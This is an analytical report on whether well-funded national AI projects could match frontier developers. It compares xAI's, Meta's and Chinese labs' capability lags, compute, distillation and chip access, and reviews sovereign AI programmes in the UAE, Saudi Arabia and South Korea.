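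xAI then put much more compute into reinforcement learning, and in July 2025 Grok 4 came within a point of the best model available. The company had raised about $22 billion by that time. If the cost of competing has since grown 3.5-fold a year, like the cost of training runs, the same feat would take around $130 billion in December 2026. This is a very rough figure, because xAI hadn't spent all the money and was also paying for chips it would use for years. It lies well above the $18–42 billion that training costs suggest for matching a fixed target, and well below Leicht's $500 billion.

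### What happened after Grok 4

xAI's progress then became uneven. By February 2026, when SpaceX took over the company, half of the twelve founders had left. Grok 4.20 came out that month and did fairly well, but Grok 4.3 Beta, released in April, scored three points lower on the ECI.

A recovery followed in the summer. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* reports that SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor. In July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Grok 4.6 came a month later and scored seven points higher than Grok 4.3 Beta. Cursor's data on how programmers use AI may well have contributed, but too much else changed in those months to say how much.

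Meanwhile, SpaceXAI was leasing its chips to its competitors. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) puts SpaceXAI's sales of computing capacity to Anthropic and Google at $26 billion a year. Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month would account for $15 billion of that, leaving about $11 billion for Google. One year of these sales exceeds Leicht's entire rental budget.

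SpaceXAI may have leased out its chips because it had more than its researchers could use well, or because it needed the cash, since its own models earned so little. Either explanation is evidence against the idea that chips are enough. A company that is short of compute but still rents it to the leader helps the leader stay ahead. A state might come under similar pressure to lease its chips if its first model disappointed and the finance ministry noticed what they could earn. But the leases also show that a failed project could recover a good part of its costs while chips are scarce.

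### Meta starts again

In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only a point behind the best model on the ECI. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was almost twelve points behind. A lack of chips doesn't explain the drop, since Meta was one of Nvidia's largest customers. By Epoch AI's estimates, Llama 4 Maverick, the better of the two models Meta released, used about a seventeenth as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B. It also had no reasoning training. Meta announced a much larger version, Behemoth, but never released it.

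Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by replacing the people in charge. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which Kan and colleagues see mainly as a way to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and the best people from one of its research teams. Meta also spent over $1 billion to buy out the venture fund of two investors, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who joined the company. By the end of June 2025, it had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers from competitors, most from OpenAI. Kan and colleagues report that some pay packages exceeded $1 billion, far above the $300 million in other accounts. Such totals usually depend on share prices and on the employee staying for years, so they overstate what Meta paid in cash.

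The new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, also got data and compute on a scale that few companies could match. Meta began recording employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements, because recordings of real office work help build realistic training tasks. In May 2026 it assigned about 3,000 engineers to build such tasks full time. Kan and colleagues compare this with Mercor, a large data supplier, whose experts logged hours equivalent to about 4,800 full-time workers in the second quarter. Meta was also building five clusters of at least a gigawatt each. Kan and colleagues expected it to own more AI compute than OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, though part of that would be used to choose posts and advertisements for Meta's apps.

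The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* calls the model the first step on a "scaling ladder", with larger models to follow. Two updates came out in July and August. In October the company released a larger model, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as state of the art for personal and professional agents.

Meta has competed on price at the same time. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) reports that Muse Ember, released in November, matches the best score of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. A cheaper small model may win customers, but it doesn't bring Meta closer to the most capable models.

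### How many months behind

The table compares both companies on one scale, using Epoch AI's ECI data from 1 September 2026. "Months behind" is the backward-looking gap at release, the number of months since any developer first released a model that scored at least as high. "Points behind" is the difference in score between the company's model and the best model released by that day.

| Release | Model | ECI | Points behind | Months behind |
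|---|---|---|---|---|
| **xAI** | | | | |
| December 2024 | Grok-2, updated version | 130.8 | 6 | 3 |
| April 2025 | Grok 3, release to developers | 139.1 | 6 | 4 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 146.9 | 1 | 3 |
| February 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 152.1 | 4 | 3 |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.3 Beta | 149.2 | 9 | 8 |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 9 | 7 |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6 | 6 |
| **Meta** | | | | |
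| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 129.0 | 1 | 1 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 133.0 | 12 | 7 |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | 152.6 | 6 | 5 |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 8 | 7 |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7 | 6 |

These are each company's smallest gaps, because a gap grows by a month every month until the next release. xAI's best model was ten months behind the day before Grok 4.20 came out, and Meta's was nearly nineteen months behind the day before Muse Spark.

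The gaps in months are approximate. Grok 4.6's 90% interval alone is consistent with a gap of five to eight months. Epoch AI also recalculates all the scores whenever it adds models and tests. Its May 2026 data gave Muse Spark 155.1 points instead of 152.6, which would have put it two months behind the frontier instead of five. A difference of a month or two between rows therefore means little. The growth in xAI's gap from about three months in 2025 to six or more in the summer of 2026 is better supported, because all three of its later models were that far behind.

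### Did the money close the gap?

On an optimistic reading, money brought xAI close to parity in about two years. Grok 4 is good evidence for this, as are votes by people who compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts xAI's rating at 1,495 in March 2026, ahead of Google and OpenAI and just behind Anthropic's 1,503. An eight-point difference means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 51% of the time. But most users can't see much difference between good answers to everyday questions, so this measure tends to hide gaps in harder work.

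Two indexes differ on how close Grok 4.6 was to the frontier in August 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, scored Grok 4.6 at 61 on its own index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Claude Opus 5. A month earlier, the firm's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) had put Grok 4.5 five points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and Muse Spark 1.1 eight points behind. On the ECI, however, Grok 4.6 was about five points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two models' 90% intervals don't overlap. Grok 4.6 did especially well on one of Artificial Analysis's tests of agents doing office work, which may explain part of the disagreement.

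By the autumn the near-parity had gone. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, which gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points. The next model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 50, so the best models from SpaceXAI and Meta in the ranking were at least eight points behind the leader, although Muse Wonder had come out two weeks earlier. Since August, the leaders had released new models and the tests had become harder to prepare for. The change in the tests may matter a lot, since the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from three points to twelve when the index changed.

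The ECI frontier also rose quickly that autumn. The best score was about 162.5 in the September data. In November, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, it was 174, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data. A follower would have had to gain more than eleven points in a few months to avoid falling further behind, though some of that increase may come from recalculated scores.

xAI was falling behind even before the jump. Its best score rose by about nine points in the thirteen months after Grok 4, while the frontier rose by fifteen. A Meta employee told Axios in the August article that the company still felt behind the frontier developers. Kan and colleagues think Meta has the best chance of catching OpenAI and Anthropic, but they didn't expect it to catch up before the end of 2026, even if everything went well. They tested Muse Spark 1.1 and decided not to move any of their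 own work to it.

Both readings are partly right. xAI quickly matched a fixed target and once came very close to the frontier, but it couldn't stay there. Meta's new laboratory cut its gap from nearly nineteen months to five with its first model, even though the team was less than a year old. It then stayed roughly half a year behind, despite having far more compute than most states could buy. On this evidence, a well-managed project with that kind of money can realistically hope to trail the frontier by about six months, but not to reach parity.

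Even this may be too encouraging, because xAI and Meta are among the more successful big spenders. Amazon, one of the richest companies in the world, released Nova Pro in December 2024, and it scored lower than GPT-4 had almost 21 months earlier. By contrast, the start-up Thinking Machines had much less money than xAI, but its best model was about nine months behind the frontier in July 2026. If such a small developer can get within nine months of the frontier, much of what xAI and Meta spent may have closed only the last few months of the gap.

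### What a state would lack

xAI and Meta could buy chips at home without an export licence or any risk of an embargo. They could also hire people who already lived nearby. Most of Meta's first recruits moved from one Californian company to another, which is a much smaller step than moving a family to Munich or Montreal. Meta's $1 billion packages would be politically impossible for most governments, and a project that paid less would have to offer something else.

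Both companies also have a founder who can overrule everyone else. Zuckerberg had new leaders and a first group of recruits within three months of Llama 4's failure, and was willing to let Meta spend more cash than it earned. Musk could merge xAI with his other companies to finance it. A coalition would need several governments to agree before it could dismiss the head of its laboratory or double the budget. But concentrated control didn't stop half of xAI's founders from leaving, and may have been one of their reasons.

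Meta's users helped it most by generating the advertising income that paid for its compute. xAI had access to the users of Musk's social network, X, but that brought in little outside money, and SpaceX eventually bought Cursor to get a product that programmers used every day. A state has no comparable source of income. It has a large workforce whose daily tasks would make useful training data, but recording civil servants would be difficult. Even Meta had to strengthen privacy protections when it recorded its employees, and let them pause the recording for half an hour at a time.

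### What a state could do better

A government can accept losses for longer than most investors. It doesn't need to lease its chips to a competitor to satisfy shareholders, and it could keep its researchers supplied with compute through a bad year. Kan and colleagues think that a long-term contract to sell compute, with no right to reclaim it, could doom Meta's project. A state could ban such contracts.

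The coalition might not be patient in practice. Meta went a year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark with almost nothing to show for its spending, and critics had already dismissed it. A minister in the same position would face questions in parliament and perhaps an election. Patience would be most useful if the coalition committed the money at the start, as Leicht recommends, so that the whole budget wasn't renegotiated after a weak first model.

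Legal powers over land and electricity are a clearer advantage. xAI had to look for a neighbouring US state with more permissive regulators, and its permission to run the turbines was temporary. A national government could choose a site, approve it and move it to the front of the queue for a grid connection. But much of xAI's speed came from reusing an existing building and renting generators, which require no special powers. A government that designed a new campus could still build more slowly than xAI did, even with every permit it wanted.

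## China's models and the measured gap

China is the only country besides the United States whose developers come close to the frontier. Most of them have spent far less than xAI or Meta, and none can freely buy the best chips. An allied government that can order as many Nvidia chips as it can pay for might therefore expect to do at least as well. Whether that expectation is sound depends on how far behind China's models really are and what has kept them close.

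### Estimates from one month to ten

American developers made every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023. Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese in 2026, and Epoch AI finds that in the first months of the year they were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed models.

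The four-month estimate of the lag is probably too low. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. Another way to measure the lag, used earlier for xAI and Meta, is to count the months since any developer first released a model that scored at least as high. This gives seven and a half months for DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025), nearly six for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) and five for Kimi K2.6 (April 2026).

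The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found somewhat larger gaps in its own tests. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out a day earlier and scored 460 points higher on CAISI's scale. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

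*How far behind are open models?* compares the dates on which closed and open-weight models first passed the same scores on 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones, whose questions aren't freely available. Since mid-2024, the gaps for Chinese models alone have been almost the same.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). It based the 2026 figure on tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

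| Measure | Models | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1–2 | scaling01 |
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | CAISI |
| ECI, early 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Estimated ECI | Kimi K3 | 4–5 | scaling01 |
| Public benchmarks | Best open-weight models | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Cyber tests | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 | UK AISI |
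| CAISI's tests | GLM-5.2 | 6 | CAISI |
| ECI, average since 2023 | Best Chinese models | 7 | Epoch AI |
| CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | CAISI |
| Private benchmarks | Best open-weight models | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%.

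These percentages are hard to convert into time. If the leader scores 80% on a test and the follower 75%, the gap is about 6%, but the follower might need anything from weeks to a year to close it. Test scores also have an upper limit, so the gap shrinks as both sides approach it. A record-low gap is therefore weak evidence that the follower is catching up.

### How good was Kimi K3?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 outscored its American rivals Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It came third on Artificial Analysis's index, one to two months behind the frontier.

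Kimi K3's estimated ECI score puts it further back, about five months behind. One reason is that it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

The biggest gap was in cyber skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether the model could build a working attack from each of 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker wants on the victim's machine, for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

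In another test, models attacked a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven.

UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for these tests, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models. The tests also compared Kimi K3 with the strongest cyber models, and it was much closer to the rest. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the vulnerability test. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 earlier, it measured 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark. The two sets of results are only roughly comparable, because GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other.

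People who use these models for work also see a gap. Cloutier and colleagues scored Kimi K3 above Fable 5 on their selection of agent benchmarks, but their firm still prefers Fable 5 for daily work. Mowshowitz estimates in *On Kimi K3* that the model is at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and adds that a month now brings more progress than it used to.

### Why the measures disagree

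Developers choose which results to publish. Moonshot's 35 benchmarks included 12 for vision and 12 for agents, but none for cyber skills or long documents. DeepSeek's own selection made V4 Pro look two months behind instead of eight. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which Chinese models did badly. Scores on independent indexes also depend on how much each skill counts. According to scaling01, 58% of Artificial Analysis's index in July came from agent tasks and short programming problems, which suited Kimi K3.

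Models that score about the same on an easy test can differ widely on a harder one. GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both score about 99% on one set of competition mathematics problems. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another language, Mythos Preview scores 80% and GLM-5.2 scores 42%.

PortBench is also private, and CAISI's results are some evidence that training towards public tests raises scores on them. GLM-5.2 is six points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of software engineering, but 36 points behind on PortBench. PortBench may be harder, but the 17-benchmark comparison shows the same pattern across many tests. Developers may have left test questions in their training data, or trained heavily on similar tasks.

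Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may work slightly worse. OpenAI also had access to most of the FrontierMath problems. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it rented, and it first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. For a government that wants a model for unfamiliar work, the gap is probably closer to eight months than two.

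All these estimates compare released models. scaling01 thinks OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger models ready in July and were holding them back because of legal uncertainty. Longer safety testing might add another month to the true gap. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays also happened in the past, since OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They put the comparable delay for Fable 5 at no more than about 114 days. If they are right, comparing only released models understates the gap but doesn't explain why it seemed to shrink in 2026.

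### From July to December

The American companies released much stronger models in the autumn. After Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, the top ECI score was about 174, compared with an estimated 155.5 for Kimi K3. The gap on Artificial Analysis's index also grew when the firm changed its tests in October.

China's newest flagship is GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that GLM-5.4 is based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets it match the performance of models three or four times that size. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person familiar with its plans said the new US limits on computing power could delay that model to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

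American models passed Kimi K3's level in February or March. If Kimi K3 was still the best Chinese model in late November, China was about nine months behind. The gap would be smaller if GLM-5.4 or another Chinese model released since July scored higher than Kimi K3. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) also writes that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

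The projected gap has also grown. In July, scaling01 calculated that Z.ai, gaining 16 points a year, would reach Mythos Preview's level at the end of 2026, almost nine months after that model's launch. On the same trend, Z.ai would reach Fable 5.2's score of 174 in October 2027, about eleven months after that model's launch. Epoch AI recalculates its scores as it adds tests, so the true increase in the gap could be larger or smaller.

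### How much compute China's developers have

China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. Individual training runs show a similar gap. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored two points lower.

Budgets may differ even more. By Denain and Wu's figures, Z.ai's research compute cost less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent in 2024. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions in July because it didn't have enough compute, according to *US-Chinese AI model*, a summary of press reports by UDLAP, a Mexican university.

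Even so, by the earlier formula, a fast follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would lag by only about eight months. That is within the range of the estimates, though the formula leaves out the time it takes to learn new methods and train a model. Only the lower estimates, of four to six months, suggest that Chinese developers have had extra help.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how much help they would need. Doubling a follower's compute shortens its lag by about two and a half months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about two and a half times as much effective compute to bring its lag down to five months.

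### Engineers and competing companies

China has more top AI researchers than any other country by the Carnegie Endowment's count of conference authors, and Chinese companies employ people who have trained large models before. Even Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports tighter export controls, says Chinese laboratories have "world-class talent" and attributes their lag to a lack of compute.

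China's AI talent is spread across several companies. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek had the highest Chinese score in December 2025, followed by Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and then Moonshot again by April 2026. The differences were small enough to be partly chance, but at least four companies could build a model of that class. CAISI had noted in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a November 2025 model, that a growing number of Chinese developers were reaching this level. Alibaba later claimed that its Qwen3.8 Max Preview was second only to Fable 5, according to NDTV.

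This competition makes China's record look better than any one company's. The measured gap uses whichever Chinese model is best at the time, so a weak release from DeepSeek doesn't widen it if Moonshot has a good one. scaling01 warns about the same effect when comparing the fastest-growing Chinese companies with the American leaders. China's record, which takes the best model from four or more developers, therefore overstates what a single national laboratory could expect.

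### Distillation

Chinese developers have also trained on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, though nobody outside the companies knows how much this helped. The best new evidence comes from the American companies' recent efforts to stop it. A single anonymous source familiar with Z.ai's plans told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for GLM-5.5's delay, but developers often miss deadlines for other reasons.

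The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weak results in cyber tests. American companies try to block dangerous answers about cyberattacks, so a model that imitates their products would be trained on few examples. But Moonshot may have given these skills little attention. Kimi K3 came first in a public ranking of web page design, ahead of Fable 5, and imitation alone probably wouldn't have put it ahead of the models it copied.

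There is a political dispute over whether the practice is legitimate. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats it as a campaign to extract American capabilities and a threat to national security. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a widely accepted industry technique and describes the American complaints as political. Neither position settles how much China gained from the technique, since it could be both widespread and very useful to a follower.

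Epoch AI judges that distillation lets a follower use several times less compute, which gives a rough upper estimate of its effect. A threefold saving would be worth about four months. The formula probably includes some of that already, because its rate of progress is based partly on distilled models.

### Foreign chips

Chinese companies trained many of their best models on Nvidia chips, which they bought legally before the controls, or smuggled, or rented abroad. Huawei's chips supply little compute compared with Nvidia's. Rented chips are especially hard to count because they don't appear in estimates of the chips in China. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for Alibaba.

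According to The Business Times' sources, Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases and expects this to become a year or more if it loses all the compute it rents overseas. If compute alone determined the pace, this would imply that at least half of Moonshot's compute is abroad. Other factors also affect the pace, and a company facing new restrictions might exaggerate the damage. But even a smaller share would mean that part of China's success depends on data centres outside China.

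If rentals added 60% to China's compute, as King thought possible, they would shorten its lag by less than two months according to the formula. They would matter much more to a start-up like Moonshot than to the country as a whole.

### State money and private money

The Chinese government publishes no total for its AI spending. The largest known sums are for chips rather than models. The third phase of the national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and a national AI investment fund launched in 2025 has 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Provinces and cities also fund data centres and start-ups, but there is no reliable total for that spending either.

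China's published plans are mostly about using AI. Brookings describes the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan and the newer AI Plus initiative as programmes to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, science, education and government. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, finds that China has focused on open models and rapid deployment, while American companies have concentrated on expensive frontier models. Neither source describes anything like Leicht's plan for a single national laboratory funded with hundreds of billions of dollars.

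Companies and their investors appear to pay for most Chinese model development. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. That is a seventh of Leicht's annual budget and less than 3% of what the five largest American technology companies planned to spend in 2026.

Start-ups have less money. Z.ai, for example, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. But CAISI notes that its market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion in the six months after it went public in January 2026, and that it plans to raise more through a second listing in Shanghai. Such companies may therefore come to find buying chips harder than raising money.

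State support surely helped to build China's universities, power supply and chip industry, all of which matter to AI developers, but there is little evidence that direct subsidies for training runs explain the short lag. The Chinese government has worsened the chip shortage by keeping out most of the H200s that the US government was willing to license.

### Will the gap hold, widen or close?

The argument that the gap is closing relies mainly on data from the first half of 2026. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that open-weight models matched the first important agent models in five to six months, compared with eight and a half months for the first reasoning model. UK AISI also saw a smaller gap in cyber skills. On Artificial Analysis's old index, Chinese models were improving so quickly that scaling01's trend lines showed them overtaking American models in late 2027. But that index has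 an upper limit, and its replacement shows a much larger gap.

Over a longer period, the gap has been fairly stable. Epoch AI's average gap of seven months since 2023 is close to CAISI's eight months in 2026. scaling01 finds that Chinese models would not catch up on the ECI if the trends continued. On both the public and private benchmarks in the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap appears to have been smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and to have grown since.

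Those who expect the gap to widen point to compute and the new restrictions. Feith argues that compute will probably be decisive, because larger models and more experiments both require it. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes developers losing chips and American model outputs at the same time. In the formula, the lag would grow by five to six months if developers lost both a threefold saving from distillation and a 60% addition from rented chips.

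That is close to a worst case, because safeguards won't stop all distillation, companies will look for ways around the rental rule, and Beijing could decide to admit more Nvidia chips. Still, the gap is more likely to widen than close in 2027, because American companies are also improving their models faster than before. The forecasts from early 2026 assumed that China would keep its access to American models and foreign data centres, but access to both is now in doubt.

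### Where another state would stand

China's record is encouraging on cost. If OpenAI's compute tripled in 2026, a tenth of its year-end total would be about 520,000 H100-equivalents. At the prices Leicht assumes, that many Blackwell chips and their data centres would cost around $20 billion. Several allied governments could afford this and could buy the chips legally. To keep the same lag, though, they would have to go on adding compute as fast as OpenAI does.

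They would also have far fewer people who know how to use it, since more of the conference authors the Carnegie Endowment counted work in China than in all these other countries combined. A new laboratory in an allied country would lack the experience of Moonshot or DeepSeek and would not have several domestic rivals to learn from. It would also face the defences against distillation unless it negotiated an exception.

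Many skilled engineers, several strong companies and a large home market haven't been enough to bring China to the frontier on a fraction of the leaders' compute. A state without these strengths should expect a lag longer than seven or eight months if it has a similar share of compute. China's experience doesn't show what a state could achieve with a frontier-sized budget, since no Chinese company is known to have had one.

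Such a state can also download China's best open-weight models. A national model costing $20 billion would have to beat them or offer something they can't, such as training data and safeguards chosen by the government. Woodward and Rogoyski describe this alternative as both more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. According to UDLAP, the US Treasury Secretary has threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that illicitly train on American models' outputs. A government could keep the models it had already downloaded, but sanctions could make it risky for banks and companies to continue using them and could reduce the supply of new ones.

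## National programmes outside the United States and China

Dozens of other governments already spend public money on their own AI, but very little of it has gone into training large models. Their results are therefore weaker evidence than the announcements suggest about whether spending can bring a state to the frontier.

### What CNAS counts

The widest survey is the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which the American think tank CNAS first published in April. It excludes the United States and China. To qualify, a project must treat domestic AI capacity as a national asset and produce infrastructure, a model or a dataset. A government must also have documented its support for the project and contributed something material, such as money, land or computing time. If the budget is public, it must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data.

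CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists 184 sovereign AI projects across 67 countries as of June 2026, up from 139 in the first edition. About 59% involve infrastructure, 32% models and 9% data. CNAS finds that the money is much more concentrated than the projects, with ten countries accounting for roughly 90% of disclosed investment and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan alone accounting for nearly two thirds.

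These totals are a poor guide to actual spending because they add plans and signed contracts to money already spent. The project count is also a weak measure because it counts a $250,000 dataset the same as a data centre costing billions.

The index is more informative about dependence on foreign companies. More than three fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects without a disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37%, but many of these may not have disclosed whose chips they use. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any computing project outside China avoiding American technology in the near term.

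### The Gulf states

The UAE has probably spent the most. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) cites a reported $148 billion of AI investment at home and abroad since the start of 2024. That is nearly a third of what Leicht would spend on a frontier project, but it includes stakes in American companies and data centres that serve foreign customers.

The United Arab Emirates came closest to the frontier in training compute in 2023, when Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B. Training the 180-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of GPT-4's training compute. The institute trained it on Amazon's cloud. Later Falcon models were much smaller. K2 Think, which a state university and the technology group G42 released in September 2025, builds on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, as Chavez (2026) notes in *Open Weights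 and Sovereign AI*.

The UAE's biggest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 GW. At the 2 kilowatts per chip measured in Abilene, it could hold 2.5 million Blackwell chips, almost as many as Leicht wants. But when the US and UAE governments announced the campus in May 2025, the US Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres. OpenAI and Oracle were to run the first gigawatt, with 200 MW due in 2026. The UAE could therefore host a frontier-sized cluster without having one of its own.

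The government has better access to a smaller system, the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which Oracle also operates. It has been running since November 2025 with more than 4,000 Blackwell chips. CNAS lists its budget as $3.54 billion, or nearly $900,000 per chip, so most of the money must go to something other than computing hardware.

Saudi Arabia's programme centres on Humain, a company its sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. Humain announced plans to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000, and later agreed to build a 500 MW data centre for xAI. The Saudi language model ALLaM builds on Meta's Llama, according to Chavez. In November 2025, the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, or their equivalent, to each of Humain and the Emirati company G42. Saudi Arabia and the UAE again needed American licences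 under the rule of November 2026.

Joshi concludes that the UAE has traded some of its reliance on China for more reliance on the United States. In return, it has gained bargaining power by hosting American computers and investing in American firms. That bargaining power may be very valuable to the UAE, but gaining it is a different goal from building a frontier model.

### South Korea's competition

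South Korea has come closest to a direct test of state support for large models. In June 2025 the government launched a competition to develop a national model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's leading models. It chose five teams, lent them chips and planned to eliminate the weakest in stages until two were left.

The teams worked with little compute. The team led by SK Telecom trained its first model, A.X K1, on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200s for about 73 days. According to CNAS, the company procured the chips itself. The model uses 33 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so the run took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1/250 of the compute used to train Grok 4. For the second half of 2026, the government raised its support to about 1,000 Nvidia B200s per team. *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) puts the leasing budget at 40 billion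 won (about $30 million) per team.

The results in August 2026 were well short of the target. Claude Opus 5 had 63 points on Artificial Analysis's index that month, so 95% would have been about 60:

| Model | Score in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 52 |
| Motif 3 (Motif Technologies) | 47 |
| Upstage | 37 |
| SK Telecom | 35 |
| LG AI Research | 31 |

The score that Willison (2026) reports for Qwen 3.8 27B is the most awkward for the Korean government. Alibaba developed the model without Korean funding, and it has 27 billion parameters, compared with 250 to 750 billion for the Korean models. Small models often do better on public tests than in daily work, but that does not easily explain a lead of at least five points.

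The government then eliminated Motif, the team with the best index score. The index counted for only 25 of the competition's 100 points, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index became a 4-point lead in the competition. Experts and users awarded another 60 points, and Motif did badly with users. The ministry explained that Motif's model was less usable and less widely applicable (Lee 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Those criteria are reasonable for a programme meant to spread AI through the economy, but they removed the wrong team if the aim was to reach the frontier.

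Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said that the gap had narrowed since the first round, but on the same day Money Today (2026) reported that the ministry was considering a major restructuring because the gap was still significant. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that by October the government had acknowledged that advances abroad, particularly Claude Mythos, had changed the competition. In reply, Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament critical of the government, wrote that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the project began, and that "What was lacking was our strategy" (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

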